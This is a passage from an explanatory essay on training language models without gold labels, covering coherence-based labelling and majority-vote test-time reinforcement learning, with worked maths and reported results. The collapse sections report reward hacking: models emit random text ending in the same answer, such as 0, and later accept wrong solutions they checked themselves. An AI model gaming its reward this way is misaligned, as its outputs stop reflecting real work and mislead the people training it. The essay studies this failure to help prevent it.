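Suppose we call the first set more coherent because its claims tend to be true or false together. Then the more coherent set is less likely to be true when the sources are good. If we call the second set more coherent, the more coherent set is less likely to be true when the sources are weak. Any ranking based only on these probabilities must therefore fail for either good or weak sources, even though both sets were equally likely to be entirely true at the start.

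Coherence can still be evidence despite this result. Bovens and Hartmann think its weakest assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence, since some pairs may not be comparable.

Erik Olsson proved a related result in 2005 for witnesses who tell the same story and may be either reliable or guessing. Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, and each has a 20% chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise picks at random. The witnesses agree perfectly however many suspects there are, but the probability that the person they name is guilty is 0.87 with 100 equally likely suspects, 0.58 with ten, and 0.69 with two.

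When one model supplies all the labels, most of Bovens and Hartmann's conditions fail. The labels aren't independent, because they come from the same training and the program chooses each one based on the others. They aren't equally reliable, because some questions are harder. The model may beat chance on school maths, but it doesn't on the poems. ICM also changes the labels to make them cohere. So the theorem doesn't apply directly to ICM, but it rules out a general guarantee even with much better sources.

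Qiu and colleagues rely on a different condition, that the model's expectations are close to the process that produces the right answers. They prove that, under this condition and with a few gold labels, favouring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy. For training with no gold labels, they offer only a conjecture. Their condition fits both the results on school maths, which is common in pretraining text, and the failure on the poems. It also means that a widespread misconception in the training text can become part of the most coherent set of labels.

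## Majority-vote rewards: training a model on its own most common answer

ICM chooses a set of labels before training a model on them, while test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) makes new labels throughout training. TTRL has the model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the model to make that answer more likely. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *TTRL* (2025) as a way to improve a model on unlabelled test questions.

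### One question, step by step

The method repeats five steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question, each with its own reasoning.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. Take 32 of the samples, and make those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.
5. Continue with the next questions, using the updated model.

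Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.4 and some other answer with probability 0.1. In the simplest version of the update, each answer's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The logit rises if the answer's reward is above average.

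| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Push if the wrong answer wins the vote | +0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Average push over many votes of 64 samples | +0.16 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Push with a gold label | −0.20 | +0.24 | −0.04 |

If the wrong answer wins the vote, the average reward is 0.5, so the push on the wrong answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. Adding each answer's push to its logit would change the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09, though real training steps are much smaller.

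In a vote of 64 samples, the wrong answer wins about 80% of the time and the right answer wins nearly all the rest, which is why the average push is weaker. It still favours the wrong answer, and each step in that direction makes the next vote more likely to pick that answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model. If each round of training reached the best balance between reward and penalty, then:

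new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 in three rounds, while the right answer's would fall from 0.40 to 0.22, 0.10 and 0.04. Relative to the wrong answer's probability, the right answer's shrinks by the same factor each round, as the accurate source's trust did under Sums. Each step of real training moves the probabilities only part of this way. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, assuming the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update strengthens it.

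### The gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions from one test at a time, without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right before and after training. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
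| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% with training. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some questions, which the worked example can't explain. Training that only taught a model to give its usual majority answer every time would make single answers as accurate as the original vote, but it wouldn't improve the vote itself.

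Some of the gain in single-answer accuracy probably comes from learning to finish an answer in the expected format. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5B model's average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so before this training the model may often have hit the limit before finishing.

The method helps less when the model has less relevant knowledge. The 1.5B model improved by 45 percentage points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 17 on the hardest. The gains also seem to depend on the subject. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, applied TTRL to a model that answers questions about images. Across 17 benchmarks, its scores rose by an average of 0.59% relative to the untrained model, hardly more than the 0.41% from a vote of 32 answers without training.

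Zuo and colleagues offer an explanation for the success on AIME, where only 37% of the voted labels were right at first but 92% of the rewards were. When the label is wrong, a sample with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total. In the worked example, where half the samples share one mistake, only 10% of the rewards would be right.

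The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model answered about 13% of the AIME questions correctly. Giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, yet would have taught the model nothing.

### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently tried nearly the same method on much larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on held-out competition problems. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME papers, voted labels at their best worked about as well as gold labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with voted labels rose for 400 to 600 steps, reached 75% of the accuracy that gold labels eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Accuracy with gold labels kept improving slowly.

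The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward because all the samples agree. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. All the sampled answers agreed, so the reward was 1. The model could still solve the problems, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

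*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by also rewarding the reasoning. The reward is higher if the intermediate steps point towards the final answer and away from the other answers in the group. This should discourage a model from writing 0 after calculating 68.4, as long as 68.4 is still the final answer in some samples. Once the final answer is 0 in every sample, there is no other answer for the reasoning to point towards.

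*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that majority-vote training on MATH made the votes of three Qwen models much less accurate after early gains. A variant that also takes votes on rephrased questions kept their accuracy stable. A model that answered 0 to every question would still get the full reward under this variant, so rephrasing makes collapse harder to reach but doesn't reduce its reward.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could solve the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no labels, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the reference penalty. Nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

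The size of the training set made more difference. In runs of 600 steps, the model never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems and always did with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that training effectively stops on a small set because the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a particular question. All the rewards for that question then equal the average, so the pushes are zero. On a large set, they suggest, new questions keep arriving, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easier way to earn the reward.

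In short runs with deliberately aggressive settings, He et al. found that seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with gold labels, so these short runs may help developers choose a model before paying for labels.

### A race that ends early

In the most dramatic failure, the model collapses onto one answer for all questions, but it can also settle on a different wrong answer to each question. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that the winning answer is usually decided in the first few steps of training.

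They used ten-option multiple-choice questions, which the model answered with a single letter, so they could read its exact probability for each option. They count a question as locked in when one answer's probability reaches 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them.

The outcome is uncertain when two answers start close together, because the first few votes can go either way. For small steps, and if every answer had its own independent logit, the law would be:

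chance that the runner-up wins = chance that a standard normal variable exceeds gap/(σ√η)

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, η is the step size, and σ measures how much randomness the votes add. The randomness has a limited effect because an answer that happens to win the first few votes becomes more likely to win the next ones, and once it has a clear lead, an unlucky vote hardly matters.

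With only two answers and groups of eight samples, σ works out at 0.49. A step size of 0.1, which is typical of Hwang and colleagues' main experiments, then gives these approximate chances:

| Leader | Runner-up | Chance that the runner-up wins |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 40% |
| 52% | 48% | 30% |
| 55% | 45% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.5% |

In the worked example, the wrong answer leads the right one by 5 to 4. If we ignore the third answer, the right answer has about an 8% chance of overtaking the wrong one. Dividing the step size by four halves the noise and cuts that chance to about 0.2%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, which is good only if the leader is right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the three models that Hwang and colleagues tested, the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of 500 questions.

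The simple law fits real networks poorly. To match the results, Hwang and colleagues had to treat the steps as 12 to 40 times their actual size. The answers share parameters, so when training pushes down the eight losing letters, it also changes the gap between the two leaders. The leader that shares more parameters with the losing letters is pushed down with them.

Before training anything, the researchers measured this sharing for each question, simulated the race and recorded their predictions. These predictions were clearly more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. A corrected version of the normal law, which needs no simulation, did almost as well on questions where no third answer joined the race.

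These are good tests because the researchers fixed the predictions in advance and repeated the work on models from two families. But the models only had to choose a letter, and Hwang and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes pages of reasoning and can answer with any number.

### Exploration and fixed references

One way to prevent lock-in is to reward unusual answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large that reward has to be.

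Suppose 63 of 64 samples give the same answer and one differs. The majority-vote reward is 1 higher for the common answer. If the program adds a bonus of c × −ln(the answer's share of the group), the bonus is c × ln 63 higher for the unusual answer. The unusual answer then gets the higher total reward if c is greater than 1/ln 63, or about 0.24. For a group of G samples with one differing answer, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

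The threshold also depends on where the program adds the bonus. GRPO, the training algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used, divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. When nearly all the samples agree, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the advantage of agreeing. A bonus added after the division is not magnified, so its coefficient must be two to three times as large.

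Hwang and Hwang find that the model always collapses when exploration is weak and always keeps its answers spread out when exploration is strong. At intermediate levels, the result can depend on how concentrated the answers were at the start. Preventing a collapse early takes less exploration than reversing one later. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

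Exploration that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority. The researchers prove that it leaves the answers in the same order, so in the worked example the right answer would survive but stay in second place. Consistent with this, the bonus in their MATH-500 test prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but lowered the accuracy of single answers. This is useful only if something else, such as a proof checker, can pick the right answer out of the 32.

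A fixed reference model can also limit collapse. The odds in He and colleagues' formula grow without limit because each round uses the latest model as its reference. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, the model that best balances reward and penalty has odds e^(1/β) times the original odds. With β = 1, the wrong answer in the worked example could never rise above 0.73. But the same limit would apply to a right answer that started at 0.5, so a penalty strong enough to prevent collapse also prevents most of the learning. A weak penalty does almost nothing to prevent collapse. With β = 0.1, the limit is above 0.9999, and Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001.

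They had more success with fixed labels, which they made by taking a vote among the original model's answers to each question and used throughout training. Training stayed stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes. With fixed labels, a model can't get much reward by answering 0 to everything, because the labels don't change when the model does.

Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed labels. In their measurements, votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but reproduced much less of the update that gold labels would have given. Fixed labels also preserve every mistake in the first vote. They seem to protect well against collapse but do little to help the model keep improving.

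### Why many wrong labels cancel

The worked example considers one question, whereas real training adds up the updates from many questions into one change to their shared parameters. Wilson and colleagues argued in October 2026 that this is why wrong votes do so little damage. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

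The first training batch included 76 questions for which the majority answer was wrong. To a first approximation, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

This works if the errors point in different directions. Suppose each of 256 questions pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and 30% of them also push it three units sideways because their labels are wrong. If the sideways pushes are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving about 26 units against 256 useful ones, so the update is off course by about 6 degrees. If they all point the same way, they add up to 230 units and the update is off by 42 degrees. A larger batch reduces the angle when the sideways pushes are independent, but not when they all point the same way.

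Wilson and colleagues divide the effect of wrong labels into *shrinkage*, where the model moves less far in the direction that gold labels would give, and *misdirection*, where it also moves in some other direction. Shrinkage alone does little harm, since it acts like a lower learning rate.

Randomly flipping rewards shrinks the average update without changing its direction. If the program flips each reward with probability ε, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong answer gets ε, so the difference between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the average update is 40% as large as it would be with none flipped.

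To test this, the researchers compared the direction of each update with the direction gold labels would give, correcting for differences that come only from choosing different questions. On the resulting scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite direction, though sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1. They flipped rewards either at random or by a shared rule that penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

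| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30% of rewards flipped based on length, training would have moved the model slightly away from where gold labels would take it. The majority vote got 7.5% of the rewards wrong and scored 0.997. Across five models, its estimates were all between 0.99 and 1.02.

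This is strong evidence that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. But the comparison covers only questions on which some samples were right and some were wrong, which was 164 of 256 for the main model. It leaves out questions on which every sample was wrong, where gold labels produce no update but majority voting still rewards the most common mistake.

### Why gold labels still won

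Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with gold labels and once with votes. After 20 steps, the direction of the voted update was still only 14 degrees from that of the gold one. Yet the results on MATH-500, which the model hadn't trained on, were different:

| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
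| Trained on votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Trained on gold labels | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Training on voted labels produced most of the improvement in the accuracy of single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the accuracy of the majority vote. The model mainly became more consistent, with a smaller gain in the number of problems it could solve.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so imperfect cancellation within a batch is probably not the main cause. The errors may instead add up from batch to batch. Over nine steps, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors in different steps were unrelated. At that rate, quadrupling the number of steps multiplies the total error by about 2.3, compared with 2.1 for unrelated errors.

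The model trained on votes also became more consistent in its mistakes. Its average voted reward started 9 percentage points above its true accuracy, and the difference grew to 15 points. With gold labels, the difference stayed at 9 or 10 points. Wilson and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole gap, and its exact size is uncertain because they did only two runs for each type of label.

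### Both accounts can be right

The per-question account predicts what happens to the model's answer to a question it keeps training on, while the per-batch account predicts how that training affects its other answers. An experiment by He and colleagues shows both effects. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong before training, then trained it on its votes. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was right, as the per-question account predicts, but the model's accuracy on AIME and AMC problems still rose.

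This can also explain how TTRL raised the accuracy of votes on MATH-500. Training on questions where the majority is right can improve the model's reasoning, which may then reverse a narrow wrong majority on another question. Wilson and colleagues saw such reversals on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems with a wrong majority, 13 had a right majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

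Hwang and colleagues also found that the initial leader won 83% of the races when they trained on one question at a time, but 68% when they trained on 64 questions together. Training on other questions can therefore decide a close race, in favour of either a right or a wrong answer, though it didn't reopen any race that had already ended.

A question's own label matters more when the model trains on that question repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues ran about 20 steps on about 29,000 problems, so few questions would have come up twice. Zuo and colleagues went through each test between 10 and 80 times. A wrong label that contributes less than 1% to one update can contribute much more over 80 passes, because it pushes the model in the same direction every time.

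The per-batch account may also explain why training on large datasets eventually collapses. A stock answer such as 0 earns a reward on every question where it wins the vote, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. On a hard question, where the other answers are scattered, a stock answer could win with a small share of the votes. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' finding that the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on easier problems. They delayed collapse considerably by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. Picking those problems by how strongly the model's own answers agreed worked about as well as picking them with gold labels.

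Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to test this. The cancellation they measured over 20 steps doesn't contradict a collapse after several hundred.

### How many gold labels would help?

Shafayat and colleagues found that a few gold labels are enough to decide when to stop training. They held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the labels only to check the model's accuracy during training, not to compute the reward. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on the other tests, so stopping there kept most of the gain.

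Shafayat and colleagues leave mixing gold labels into the training itself for future work, so the number needed to prevent collapse is still an open question. A simple model suggests that it depends heavily on timing.

Suppose the model answers 0 with the same probability on every question, and otherwise gets half of the questions right. There are three stages:

- While 0 is still losing the votes, voted labels already push it down, and no gold labels are needed to stop it.
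- Once 0 wins the votes, each voted question pushes it up, and each gold-labelled question pushes it down half as hard. Two thirds of the questions would need gold labels to stop it from growing.
- Once every sample says 0, all the rewards for a question are equal, whether its label is voted or gold. Neither kind of label can then change anything.

A small share of gold labels would therefore do little to counteract bad majority-vote rewards but would work well for detecting when training goes wrong, which is consistent with the success of early stopping. GRPO's scaling would change the two-thirds figure somewhat.

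Timing matters for single questions too. In the worked example, a gold label at the start pushes the right answer up by 0.24. If the right answer has already fallen to 4%, the push is only 0.04, and there is a 27% chance that a group of 32 samples doesn't contain the right answer, in which case the label has no effect. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their predictions to find questions whose outcome is still open and labeling those. An exploration bonus could keep the right answer among the samples until a label arrives.

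A program that can check answers can replace some gold labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such checks to correct votes for a "false-popular" answer, whose share would otherwise grow with every round. A study by He and colleagues tested a weaker check on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, and its verdicts were the reward. At first the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that its own check accepted, but they then recovered, and the model's true accuracy kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so even a fairly weak model can do it. The same approach would be less reliable for a question such as when Dr Hall qualified, because a model that has learned the wrong date would also approve it.
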